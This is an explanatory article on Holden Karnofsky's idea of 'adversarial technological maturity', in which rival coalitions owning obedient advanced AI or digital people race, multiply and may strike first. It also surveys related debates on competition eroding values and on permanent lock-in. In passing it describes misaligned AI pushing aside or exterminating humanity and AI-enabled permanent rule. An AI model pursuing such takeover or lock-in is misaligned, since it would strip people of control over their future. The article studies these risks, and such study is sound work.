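# Adversarial technological maturity: Holden Karnofsky's account of rivalry after advanced technology

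## What Karnofsky described in 2021

Adversarial technological maturity is Holden Karnofsky's name for a world in which highly advanced technology already exists, probably because AI helped to invent it, and rival coalitions are still contending for influence. The AI does what its operators want, and the danger is that the operators have reason to race one another and sometimes to strike first. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) ranked this as the second-worst way for humanity to enter a future of advanced AI, better only than misaligned AI, which pursues its own objectives against what humans want.

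Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the risks of AI, now called Coefficient Giving. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic, another AI developer, in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* (2025) that Karnofsky works on Anthropic's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models.

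The idea appears in the second-to-last post of a series published on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021. He argued in the series that the 21st century could be the most important one humanity ever has, because AI might bring on a new kind of civilisation within decades. In introducing *The Most Important Century*, he wrote that this civilisation could fill the galaxy and remain stable for billions of years. He put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) arriving by 2036 at more than 10%, by 2060 at about 50% and by 2100 at about two thirds. In his summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he credited much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and acknowledged the influence of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The passage on rivalry is hard to understand without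 two ideas from earlier in the series.

### Automated research and the productivity explosion

Karnofsky introduced the term PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). It refers to AI that can do essentially all the human work that goes into speeding up science and invention. PASTA might be a single system or a collection, with some AIs writing papers, others checking them for errors, and "manager" AIs handing out the work. He thought AI narrower than a general human-like intelligence would be enough for this.

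Karnofsky had explained a few weeks earlier, in *The Duplicator* (2021), why this should make an economy explode and not merely grow somewhat faster. The post imagines a machine that makes instant copies of adults. In standard models, an economy's output depends on its labour, capital and productivity. People supply the labour and have the ideas that raise productivity. For most of history, more output also led to more people, because families could feed more children, and more people had more ideas, so growth kept accelerating. This feedback loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer, and extra output went into comfort instead of population. A copying machine would restore the loop, because extra output could again lead to more people, without the two decades it takes to raise them.

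Karnofsky's toy example starts with 100 people who produce one unit each. It takes 10 units to make one copy of a person, so the population grows by 10% in the first year, while the year's new ideas raise productivity by 5%. In the second year 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units, which is enough to increase the population by 10.5%. The growth rate keeps rising every year because more productive people can make more copies. The numbers eventually became too large for his spreadsheet, whereas a version in which the population grew exponentially, at a fixed rate, ran for about a thousand simulated years without trouble. He concluded that an economy which had been doubling every few decades could double every year or every month, until it ran short of energy and matter.

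This could fail in at least two ways. Good ideas may become harder to find, and growth accelerates only if the number of minds looking for them increases faster than the difficulty. There is also an open debate, as Karnofsky acknowledged, about whether the history of the world economy follows the accelerating pattern.

PASTA would play the same role as the copying machine. AI systems can copy themselves and run at different speeds. If they were as good as human researchers at finding cheaper ways to build more such systems, the feedback loop would resume, with AIs in place of people. Karnofsky argued that the AI of 2021 did not already have this effect because it could do only part of the work, so innovation was still limited by the number of people, which grows slowly.

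### Digital people

Of the inventions such an explosion could produce, Karnofsky gave most attention to digital people, hypothetical conscious persons who run as software. The simplest case is a simulation of a particular human, detailed enough to react to virtual weather or a virtual inbox just as that human would. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he was mostly thinking of people created by mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, but he also counted beings quite unlike us whom we might still regard as humanity's descendants.

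In 2021 nobody knew how to make a digital person, as Karnofsky said in the companion *Digital People FAQ*. He guessed that existing computers might already be powerful enough, and that the hard part was understanding what a brain does well enough to copy it. He could not say when human neuroscientists would manage that on their own. He thought it might happen within decades only because PASTA could do the neuroscience.

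Digital people matter for rivalry because their numbers could grow so fast. A human population needs a generation to double, but a digital person could become two immediately and a hundred soon after, each with the original's skills and memories. Digital people could also think faster than biological humans, perhaps by thousands or millions of times, a range for which Karnofsky cited the book *Age of Em*. At a thousandfold speed-up, a digital person could do about nineteen years of work in a week. They could also live wherever a computer can run, so a settlement in space would need raw materials, energy and room, which are abundant in the galaxy, but not air, soil or a tolerable climate.

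Karnofsky inferred from the numbers and speed of digital people that they would become the dominant political and military players, and would probably decide what life was like for everyone with a biological body. He argued that they would be conscious, but his inference about their power does not depend on this. He wrote in the FAQ that simulations without any inner life would still believe themselves conscious, and could set out to spread through space and preserve the values they cared about.

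One sentence near the end of *The Duplicator*, published in July 2021, mentions a possible "dystopian race" in which people copy themselves as often as they can in the hope of taking over the population. Eight weeks later, on 14 September, Karnofsky named this danger "adversarial technological maturity" and included it in a ranking.

### Four transitions, from worst to best

The ranking in the September post covers ways in which the world might pass from today's humans to digital people, AI or something else very different from us as the main force in events. From worst to best, it runs:

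1. Misaligned AI. AI systems seek to expand through space in pursuit of objectives of their own. They push aside humans, or everything humans value, and may drive humans extinct.
2. Adversarial technological maturity. The technology serves its owners, and the owners race or fight each other.
3. Negotiation and governance. Countries see that rivalry coming and agree on limits beforehand.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide together what future they want.

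Karnofsky added that there were probably many kinds of transition he had not named. His practical conclusions were conditional on the ordering being correct.

The second entry is four short paragraphs long, with its definition in a footnote. Together, the entry and footnote describe a scenario in which highly advanced technology already exists, likely with AI's help, and more than one coalition is vying for influence over the world. The technology is digital people, or AIs that are not misaligned, that can copy themselves without limit and expand through space. The scenario doesn't require digital people, since obedient AI could multiply on its owners' behalf. The rivals don't have to be states either. Karnofsky wrote of "countries/coalitions", and also of people when he discussed who might attack whom.

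### Why everyone hurries, and why some attack

In such a world, Karnofsky wrote, there might be intense pressure to move and multiply as fast as possible in order to gain influence. He did not work through the arithmetic, but an example shows how the pressure could arise. Suppose two coalitions of equal size can each double their digital workforce every month, the faster of the two rates he had imagined for an economy with a copying machine. One pauses for six months to test its systems and settle what rights its new citizens will have. By the time it starts again, its rival is 64 times as large, and the ratio stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate. If influence follows numbers, the pause has cut the first coalition's share of influence from half to less than 2%. Both sides can work this out in advance, so even a coalition that would much prefer a slow transition has to keep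 pace with its least patient rival or accept that the rival will make the decisions.

This argument assumes that a larger population would have more influence. That is not always true today, since a large population with few resources may have little influence. But digital people could do research, build more computers and pilot robots, so the larger population would normally also be richer and better armed. This holds only while there are computers for new copies to run on, and limits on energy and materials would eventually stop the doubling on Earth. A coalition that wanted to keep growing would then have to expand beyond Earth, which is presumably why Karnofsky's description includes expansion through space. An enforced agreement on each side's share would also weaken the pressure to grow quickly, since neither side could gain a larger share by growing faster.

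A second pressure is the fear that one side could win permanently. Karnofsky believed that a regime of digital people might hold power permanently across a large part of the galaxy, because digital people need not age or die and their rulers could program their surroundings to prevent change. His extreme case was permanent control by a single digital person, or by that person and their copies.

A state that dislikes its neighbour's regime can usually wait, because regimes weaken and rulers die. Waiting is much less attractive if the regime may last for ever. It also gives the rival time to multiply and spread to places that are hard to reach, so an early attack is more likely to work than a later one. A coalition with no wish to rule anybody could conclude that it should attack early merely because it suspected another of wanting to rule. The other coalition, aware of the suspicion, would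 then have its own reason to attack first. Karnofsky's claim is about coalitions that "suspect each other", so it can hold even if every suspicion is false.

The two pressures probably make each other worse, although Karnofsky did not say so. To outsiders, a coalition that multiplies quickly to avoid falling behind looks much like one preparing to take over. Its rapid growth therefore gives rivals reason to suspect a takeover, and their suspicion gives it another reason to grow quickly.

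Karnofsky said only that the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict, because the technological advances behind it would be too. His earlier post on PASTA gives some idea of the advances he meant. In it, he mentioned devastating bioweapons and robot armies that could wipe humans out, and he allowed that humans could use them for their own purposes. Governments ordinarily predict how a war would go from what they know of each other's forces. If AI compresses decades of weapons research into months, that knowledge will go out of date almost immediately, and a side may not know how even its own newest weapons would perform in practice. This uncertainty could restrain both sides, since neither could count on winning, or it could tempt a side to attack while it has a lead that it expects to lose within a year. Karnofsky did not try to settle which was more likely, and he wrote only that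 rivalry "could" lead to war.

### Neighbouring ideas

This scenario differs from misaligned AI, although both involve powerful machines and a ruined future. Misaligned systems pursue objectives that their makers did not intend, whereas the systems in this scenario do what their owners want. The harm comes from what the owners want to do to each other, or fear that others will do to them. A complete technical solution to misalignment would therefore not solve this problem. It might even make the problem possible, since a coalition can hardly send out a billion copies of a system that will not act for it.

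A conflict might not fit neatly into one of the ranked scenarios. In the PASTA post, Karnofsky also imagined a conflict between AI systems with different goals that humans, with goals of their own, control only partly. Such a conflict would have features of both scenarios. The September definition separates them by assuming that the AI is not misaligned, but a real rivalry under time pressure might well involve systems that nobody had tested thoroughly enough to know whether they were misaligned.

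Karnofsky seems to have worried more about a different confusion, which he addressed in a footnote. The same post discusses a "competition" frame, the view that what matters most is which countries, companies or people lead in advanced AI. He deliberately chose very different words for the two ideas. Competition is a strategy for the period before advanced AI exists, whereas adversarial technological maturity is a state of the world after it does, so the term is not a name for today's race to build AI. Competition may or may not lead to adversarial technological maturity. A government might take the competitive view, develop advanced AI long before anyone else, and then make a series of good decisions that prevent the adversarial condition from ever arising. Or a country might make the condition more likely by competing badly. The post does not say how, but perhaps a leader that would have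 been careful loses its head start, and several coalitions develop advanced AI at about the same time.

The word "maturity" can also mislead. Technological maturity usually means the point at which nearly everything that can be invented has been. This usage draws on a hypothesis of Bostrom's, described in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*, that humanity will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow if it keeps trying. Karnofsky's condition requires only highly advanced technology. His account of the war would not work at full maturity, because with nothing left to invent there would be no surprising new weapons, and rivals could in principle know exactly what they faced. The condition could begin while invention was at its fastest, which is the source of a good part of its danger.

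### How firm the ranking is

Karnofsky did not explain at length why he ranked adversarial technological maturity as a better outcome than misaligned AI. The natural reading is that misaligned AI might sideline everything that any human values, while a race or a war between coalitions would at least leave some people in control, pursuing their own goals. How much better that is depends on what those goals are. In a footnote, he conceded that the order "isn't absolute" because some versions of the adversarial outcome could be worse than misaligned AI. His example is one in which power goes to people who deliberately inflict suffering. A cruel ruler would want to make people suffer, whereas an equally powerful AI that was indifferent to humans would have no particular reason to do so.

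Karnofsky gave no probability for rivalry between the owners of obedient AI and cited no survey on it, although the post gives numbers on other questions. It repeats his forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and on misalignment it cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the danger below 5% and others above 95%. The closest he came to an estimate for rivalry was saying that misaligned AI and adversarial technological maturity both had "a real chance" of making the whole future of humanity and its successors much worse than it could be.

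## Whether competition would crowd out what people value

Karnofsky saw a risk that this kind of rivalry would leave much of the galaxy in a bad state. He gave part of his reason in a footnote to the 2021 post, where he wrote that faster, less careful parties could soon outnumber the others and determine the galaxy's future. A coalition that pauses once, for six months, falls behind by a fixed ratio, but the ratio keeps growing if a coalition is always slightly slower.

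Suppose two coalitions start with a million digital workers each. The careful one checks every new copy and doubles its numbers every 12 months, while the hasty one skips the checks and doubles every 10. After ten years the careful coalition has doubled ten times and the hasty one twelve times, so the hasty one has four times as many workers, or 80% of the total. After twenty years it has sixteen times as many, or about 94%. The ratio doubles every five years for as long as these growth rates hold.

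These figures hold only if neither side runs out of space, energy or materials. That is a demanding condition, because by year twenty the hasty coalition has about 17 trillion workers, all of whom need computers. The figures also leave out attack and defence, as well as trade, which might give the slower side some benefit from the faster side's growth. The careful coalition grows to about a million times its original size and ends up a small minority only because its rival grows more.

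How much this matters depends on what the hasty coalition does with its share. If the coalition is impatient but wants roughly what everyone else wants, the loss may be modest. Karnofsky's footnote also mentions a longer-run risk that competition keeps changing the winners until they no longer care about anything worth having.

### What selection might remove

Karnofsky cited Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) for that risk. Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution, having produced consciousness and culture, will go on producing good things. In one of his scenarios, digital people outsource parts of their own minds. A person might rent an arithmetic module to do the accounts, later a language module, and eventually an "executive" module that makes decisions on their behalf. Doing all this unaided becomes a hobby, like knitting one's own cardigans, and people who insist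 on it lose ground to those who outsource. In the end the economy may consist of components far more intelligent than anything alive today, none of them conscious. Bostrom feared that the machines replacing brains would have no experiences, though he did not object to the replacement itself.

In Bostrom's other scenario the workers remain conscious but have no fun. Humans enjoy jokes, love, games and art because the dispositions behind them were adaptive in the past, but those dispositions may not be adaptive in future. The fittest worker might be one who does drab, repetitive work without a break. Bostrom was sceptical that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copies do not need, and an auditor could verify a worker's abilities more efficiently.

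He thought people had escaped this so far because their preferences are out of date. Most do not want as many descendants as possible, and children take years to grow up, so for a long time the economy has grown faster than the population. Digital people who did want copies could double their numbers in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall towards subsistence. Settling space at the speed of light would not help for long, because the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time while the population grew exponentially.

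Bostrom distinguished dying out from shrinking to an ever smaller share of the whole, as the careful coalition does in the illustration, and regarded both as disasters. Even if people who care about good lives keep everything they own, their competitors take the unclaimed part of the universe, which could have supported many more such lives.

His remedy was to tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind worth having. A country could not sustain this alone, because it would fall behind countries that cared only about output, and if it foresaw this, it might drop the policy before any rival overtook it. The remedy therefore needs what he called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. He admitted that this could raise the risk of a permanent and oppressive global regime. He thought nobody had good grounds to confidently dismiss either scenario, though he did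 not claim that either would happen.

Scott Alexander took a firmer view in a 2014 blog post that Karnofsky's footnote also cites. He was fairly sure that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must eliminate anything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. Copying multiplies whichever version of a mind earns most, and editing produces leaner versions without a chance mutation. An agent that starts out rich can indulge itself for a while, but eventually it runs out of reserves or its rivals copy whatever gave it the advantage.

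This conclusion holds only if competitors remain so evenly matched that none can make a sacrifice without being outcompeted, for as long as the competition lasts. Alexander thought it more likely that a single power would come to dominate. He also warned readers that he should have written the second half of the post as science fiction.

### Postponing the good things

Carl Shulman, one of the people Karnofsky credited for much of his thinking, published an answer to this kind of argument in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding. Devoting no resources to happiness gives the Locusts little advantage, because the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies within reach before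 they turn to making good lives.

The Eudaimonians' only disadvantage is that their probes must carry instructions for creating something worthwhile at the end. A self-copying probe already needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this. Since stored data would be a small part of the probe's mass, they might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Differences in luck, such as meteorite impacts, would matter far more.

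With endless room, even a penalty of a trillionth would eventually be fatal. Shulman pointed out that room is limited, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Suppose the two coalitions compete for territory in our galaxy, which has a few hundred billion stars. A coalition that begins with one star system can double its territory only about 40 times before it has filled the galaxy. If the hasty coalition doubles 20% more often than the careful one, as before, it finishes with roughly 100 times as much territory. If it doubles only 1% more often, it finishes with about 57% of the total. The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty for being careful, though this calculation ignores the limit that the speed of light puts on expansion.

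Shulman answered two further worries. The first was that an instruction to create good lives might mutate away as it was copied. He replied that this need not happen, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. The second was that colonists might burn whole solar systems for a slight gain in speed. The Eudaimonians would at first have to do the same, but he argued that they would have less and less reason to as the universe filled up, and no reason to burn the last places they reached.

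The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, modelled a colonisation race, assuming that after a million years of searching, technology no longer improves much and is almost equally available to everyone. The colonists could hardly win by having better machines, so their aims would matter a great deal. Karnofsky's rivals, by contrast, would begin while invention was still very fast, when a technological lead of a few months could easily outweigh any difference in values. In a comment on the post, Hanson accepted Shulman's argument, provided that the patient side controlled a large part of the frontier at the start, but added that it would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

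Under Shulman's argument, the Eudaimonians may still have to share the accessible universe with the Locusts. An even split without waste would be about half as good as having all of it, but still enormously good.

### Who would own the winners

Karnofsky returned to the question early in 2023, in an appendix to *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He supposed that humanity had avoided the worst catastrophes, left out any special role for AI, and asked what life would be like if the future arrived sooner. Even ruthless chief executives allow their staff some leisure today, because they can only hire people who insist on it. A firm of digital people could copy its most productive workers just before they started work and give the copies no time off. The organisations that devoted everything they had to acquiring more might eventually fill most of the galaxy.

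Karnofsky saw two reasons for hope. First, the competition might be legal and subject to property rights, with the profits going to investors. Those investors might be ordinary people who own shares through mutual funds, as many do now, and spend the proceeds on nice things. Second, citing Shulman, he thought advanced technology might make a "cheap utopia" possible, in which a small surplus supports a great many good lives. On balance, he guessed average quality of life would probably end up higher than it is today, although he was "very far from confident".

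The investors might not be people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander had described a company that makes batteries for the trucks that move raw materials, and that is owned by a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm. If the whole economy worked like this, it could keep growing without benefiting any human investor.

The existence of ordinary shareholders would not settle whether competition crowds out what people value, either. If the tireless workers are conscious and greatly outnumber the shareholders, average quality of life depends mostly on the workers. Property rights also need an enforcer, and rival coalitions that might go to war have no authority above them. Karnofsky's hope therefore fits a peaceful market better than it fits adversarial technological maturity.

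### Rivals that cannot be bargained with

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thought people too often confuse. One is a race that leaves every competitor worse off than an available alternative would. For example, two states might build huge arsenals when both would prefer small ones, or colonists might waste resources on speed when all of them would rather go slower. Since everyone would gain from stopping such a race, the competitors could in principle agree to stop, and Carlsmith was optimistic that this would often work.

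The problem is harder if some values are inherently less competitive than others, so that holding them is itself a handicap. Carlsmith distinguished this from human workers losing their jobs to AI, which he took more or less for granted. Human values might still direct the work of highly competitive AIs, just as parents who hire a guard for their children supply the values while the guard supplies the labour.

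The optimistic answer is the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. Carlsmith took the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who wants to maximise happiness can, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, gather resources in exactly the same way as a machine maximising paper clips, and differ only in what they build at the end.

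Carlsmith also used locusts to show how the assumption can fail. His locusts might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paper-clip machine would prefer to use the galaxy for paper clips, so it would gladly agree to a truce. The locusts have no other use for the galaxy and would gain nothing from a truce. Shulman's patient colonists would match the locusts only while the extra speed gained more resources than it destroyed.

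Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith listed more familiar ones. An agent that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both. An agent that protects fragile biological humans has a burden that a rival without humans does not. A rival that doesn't care what its descendants value saves the effort of keeping those values stable. Less reflective agents may also gain an advantage, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. This last case is the closest to Karnofsky's "less-careful parties", and it can arise among agents who have ordinary values but act hastily.

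Postponement helps little in these cases. A coalition can wait until the race is over to build a paradise, but decent treatment of its workers has to come during the race, while they are doing the work.

To deal with such rivals, Carlsmith considered bans on creating agents with locust-like values and mandatory limits on reproduction, space settlement, technological progress and military build-up. He found these measures frightening, and compared them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. They would require great foresight, including about conflicts within the enforcing power. In practice, the result might be tyrannical, incompetent or stagnant, and worse than the competition it replaced.

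He also asked whether a world of locusts would be as empty as it sounds. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He was less hopeful that they would feel pleasure, and saw little reason to expect them to be kind to the weak. He concluded that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from locust-like values, despite the risks.

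### Competition as a source of values

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that human values came out of fierce competition, so it is odd to assume that fierce competition must destroy them. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection, along with the anger that makes people punish cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as honour and justice. He expects that a society of many competing AIs would discover something similar.

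Competition also doesn't always produce uniformity. Plankton have few spare resources and live in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which erodes its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compared it to weaker parties forming a coalition against whoever is about to take over.

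But his argument depends on conditions that AIs might not meet. Cooperation benefits agents when they have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and can gain from trade. The gaps in power among AIs might be very large. AIs might also be able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, and would then not need general rules such as "do not steal". Or they might read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible. Cooperation would then flourish, but many human values would lose their purpose.

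One reader replied that competition does not systematically produce goodness, and that nothing else does either. Millidge mostly agreed. He said that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, but that cooperation among AIs need not include humans or match what people regard as good. This is a large concession, because humans usually cooperate with others of roughly similar strength, and their treatment of farm animals suggests that those who are much weaker may be treated badly.

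### The deciding premise

The pessimistic case depends on some competitors gaining a lasting advantage by giving up things that others value and cannot postpone. If the advantage is as small as Shulman's trillionth, the race will end long before it matters, but an advantage closer to the 20% in the illustration would leave the careful side with about 1% of the total after a few dozen doublings. Nobody has measured the size of this advantage, and it could differ greatly from one value to another.

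The premise also requires that such competitors appear. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) grants that ruthless strategies would probably win among equally intelligent agents chosen at random from all possible designs. But developers don't choose at random. Training is expensive and new models build on old ones, so the first superintelligent systems will probably resemble today's models and come from a tiny part of that space. Carlsmith similarly admitted that it was slightly unfair of him to pick, from all conceivable values, exactly those that would beat good ones.

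This makes locusts less likely but is much less reassuring about haste. Bostrom observed that some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. In Karnofsky's scenario the AI does what its owners want, so even a well-designed system would multiply as fast as an impatient owner told it to.

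## Whether rivalry prevents permanent rule or leads to it

Competition can erode values only while it lasts. Karnofsky also feared that it would end with a winner nobody could ever remove. He gave his reasons for thinking this possible in his July 2021 post on digital people.

A virtual world for digital people need not decay or run short of anything while its server keeps running, and whoever controls the software can make it resist change. Karnofsky gave the example of a community of digital people that forms its own government, either by overpowering its existing government or with that government's consent. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals human rights protections. Its head, who wants to stay in power forever, gains access to the virtual environment's source code or sends robots to alter the server. The environment then blocks any action that would change who is in power,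 or resets itself to an earlier state. A reset can include the people, so the rebels might not remember even a successful revolt.

Karnofsky found this disturbing, but he noted that the same tools could keep dictators from ever gaining power, or protect certain human rights permanently. The software would preserve whatever its controller chose, so much depends on who has control at the start. In the opening post of *The Most Important Century*, he suggested that whoever ran the expansion into space might be able to choose the settlements' rulers and values for billions of years.

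People outside the environment could still hack or destroy the server. Karnofsky replied that, after a long period of settling space, the server might be light years from anyone who wanted to do so. That is plausible in a galaxy without serious rivals, but in adversarial technological maturity somebody probably would want to.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson criticised the idea the same month on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and he and Karnofsky briefly discussed it in the comments. As Karnofsky summarised the objection, a government with complete control over its own society is still open to attack from outside, and such attacks could keep the world changing indefinitely.

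The September post treats permanent rule as one of the dangers of rivalry, but if Hanson was right, rivalry prevents it. Coalitions would then also have less reason to attack early, although they would still be under pressure to multiply quickly.

The two positions differ on whether this contest would end. They don't strictly contradict each other, because a contest can stay open for a long time and then end.

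### How attacks from outside might stop

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (November 2021), approached the problem by asking why no emperor or dictator has managed to keep a society fixed. He thought technology could remove five of the reasons:

- Rulers die, and a lot changes when they hand power to children or allies. Digital people need not die.
- Each generation replaces the last and brings different values. An immortal population could quickly fill all the room it had, after which there might be no new generations.
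- Governments can see and control only a small part of what goes on. A ruler who controlled the server could monitor everyone on it, and use copies of himself as enforcers.
- Changes in climate and shortages of resources upset societies. Advanced technology could make such shocks very rare, and digital people need few resources.
- Most governments today are trying to improve people's lives and do not want to freeze society. Improvements might eventually run out, and a government could then prefer to keep what it had.

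Removing death alone might do little to prolong a dictator's rule. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. It also cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be true if most dictators fall to coups, revolts or wars long before old age, while well-established party regimes change mainly when their leaders die. A ruler would then need the other changes on Karnofsky's list as well as immortality.

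Karnofsky argued that a government's reluctance to freeze its society, even if it could, offers little protection in the long run, because a society that rejects lock-in can change its mind at any time and may never get out if it chooses lock-in even for a few years. If the chance of choosing lock-in were 1% per century, the chance that it had happened would be about 63% after 10,000 years and above 99.99% after 100,000 years. Digital people running a thousand times faster than humans would live through 10,000 years in a decade.

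The argument fails if the yearly chance falls quickly enough towards zero. A society might do this by permanently banning anyone from building a resetting environment, but the ban itself would then be locked in. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly notes that if lock-in ever becomes permanently very unlikely, some stabilising has probably already happened.

The sixth source of change was competition between societies, and Karnofsky did not expect technology to remove it so easily. Governments of digital people could still attack one another, or negotiate under the threat of attack. He saw three ways this competition might still stop.

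One power might get too far ahead. Karnofsky suggested that developing PASTA a few months before anyone else could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. If AI did a century's worth of research every month, for example, a coalition that started three months early would be three centuries ahead when its rival began. It might take control of the whole Earth, and since there are no signs of intelligent life elsewhere, there might be nobody left to attack it. The leader would still have to disarm rivals who might have terrible weapons, which Karnofsky did not discuss. It might also have to hurry, because its lead would shrink once it started running out of things to discover.

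Alternatively, the major powers might foresee this danger, divide the galaxy between them, and commit never to enter each other's territory. Karnofsky was unsure whether anyone could enforce such a commitment. If it held, it would end the threat of conquest, but also any hope of outside rescue for people living under a tyrant. Negotiation, which he ranked above rivalry, could therefore make a tyranny permanent within its own borders unless the agreement protected the people living there.

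Finally, settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Established settlements would then be practically safe without a treaty. Karnofsky added that weaker versions of these conditions might be enough in combination. Attacks might remain possible but bring such heavy losses that nobody wanted to risk a general war.

Only a decisive lead would give one ruler control of everything. A division of territory or strong defences would leave several powers in place, each able to make its own society permanent in whatever form it chose. Hanson's objection therefore counts against permanent rule only if, for as long as the future lasts, rivals stay fairly evenly matched, attacks remain worth making and no agreement holds. That seems unlikely over billions of years, although competition that appeared to have ended could resume if a new weapon made safe settlements vulnerable again.

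### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky then divided the possible futures into three broad types. In "full discretionary lock-in", nearly every source of change has disappeared, and a government, coalition or negotiated arrangement fixes whatever features of its society it chooses. In "predictable competitive dynamics", societies control everything within their borders but still face military competition, and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings would probably fill most of the galaxy. In "true dynamism", events stay open and unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately acted to prevent the other two outcomes and to enforce some diversity and even randomness.

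Karnofsky uses the middle category to answer Hanson's critique. He read the critique as predicting a world in which the population grows until almost everyone has to work almost all the time to survive. Rivalry could therefore prevent any ruler from staying in power permanently and still produce a world whose general character nobody could change.

This removes the apparent contradiction only if competition has a predictable result, and whether it does depends on how large an advantage ruthless competitors gain. If the advantage is small, societies of many different kinds could go on competing militarily for a very long time, and the world would be truly dynamic without anyone having designed it that way.

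The problem with deliberately protecting dynamism is that someone would need enough power to stop both would-be permanent rulers and runaway competitors, and would have to keep that power indefinitely. Karnofsky partly accepted this, writing that if a truly dynamic world came about when permanent rule or runaway competition could have come about instead, creating it might still be the most important development of all time.

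The three futures support Karnofsky's broader claim about the century better than they support the September ranking. If this century determines which of them comes about, the century matters enormously whatever the outcome. But to justify fearing rivalry, we would need to know which future rivalry makes more likely, and Karnofsky did not estimate this. He gave the three equal odds, but only as an example.

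Karnofsky called his original discussion in this part of the series "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy. He was still "far from confident" in the November version. He thought most of the spirit of his hypothesis would survive without lock-in, since this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the handover to something very unlike us. His account of rivalry would be weakened more, because a defeat might not be permanent.

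### How long a society could stay the same

Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later provided much of the missing analysis in *AGI and Lock-in*. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper also defines lock-in more broadly than Karnofsky does. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is independent groups scattering into space in different directions, after which worldwide coordination is permanently impossible. Karnofsky's predictable competition is a kind of lock-in by this definition, even though no ruler is permanent. The three conceded that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision from a thoughtful one that people are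 unlikely to reverse.

They argued that AGI would make it possible to store values in far more detail than writing allows. We cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a new technology. A future institution could preserve a whole mind and ask it new questions. That mind could be a simulated human brain or an AI that had studied the wishes of the institution's founders.

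Digital error correction would keep the stored version intact. In the simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the value that most of them share. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong between checks. With three copies, the chance that at least two fail together and make the majority wrong is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in a hundred million. The computer repairs the faulty copies after each check, so errors do not build up. It can protect calculations similarly by doing each part several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common result. If a calculation becomes a thousand times longer, each part needs only a fixed number of extra repetitions to keep the overall risk of error the same.

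This works if errors are largely independent. Copies in distant places would guard against an earthquake at one data centre, but not against an enemy who set out to destroy all of them.

Perfect storage doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep acting on the stored values, because it has to keep learning and its values may shift as it does. An institution could restart an untouched early copy for each difficult decision, or have many AIs with slightly different backgrounds vote. A very cautious institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate internal drift. They were less certain of this than of the claims about storage, and this conclusion depends on somebody first learning how to give AI the intended goals.

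They were especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Over billions or trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they thought it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they considered the arguments robust enough to justify a probability of at least 20%.

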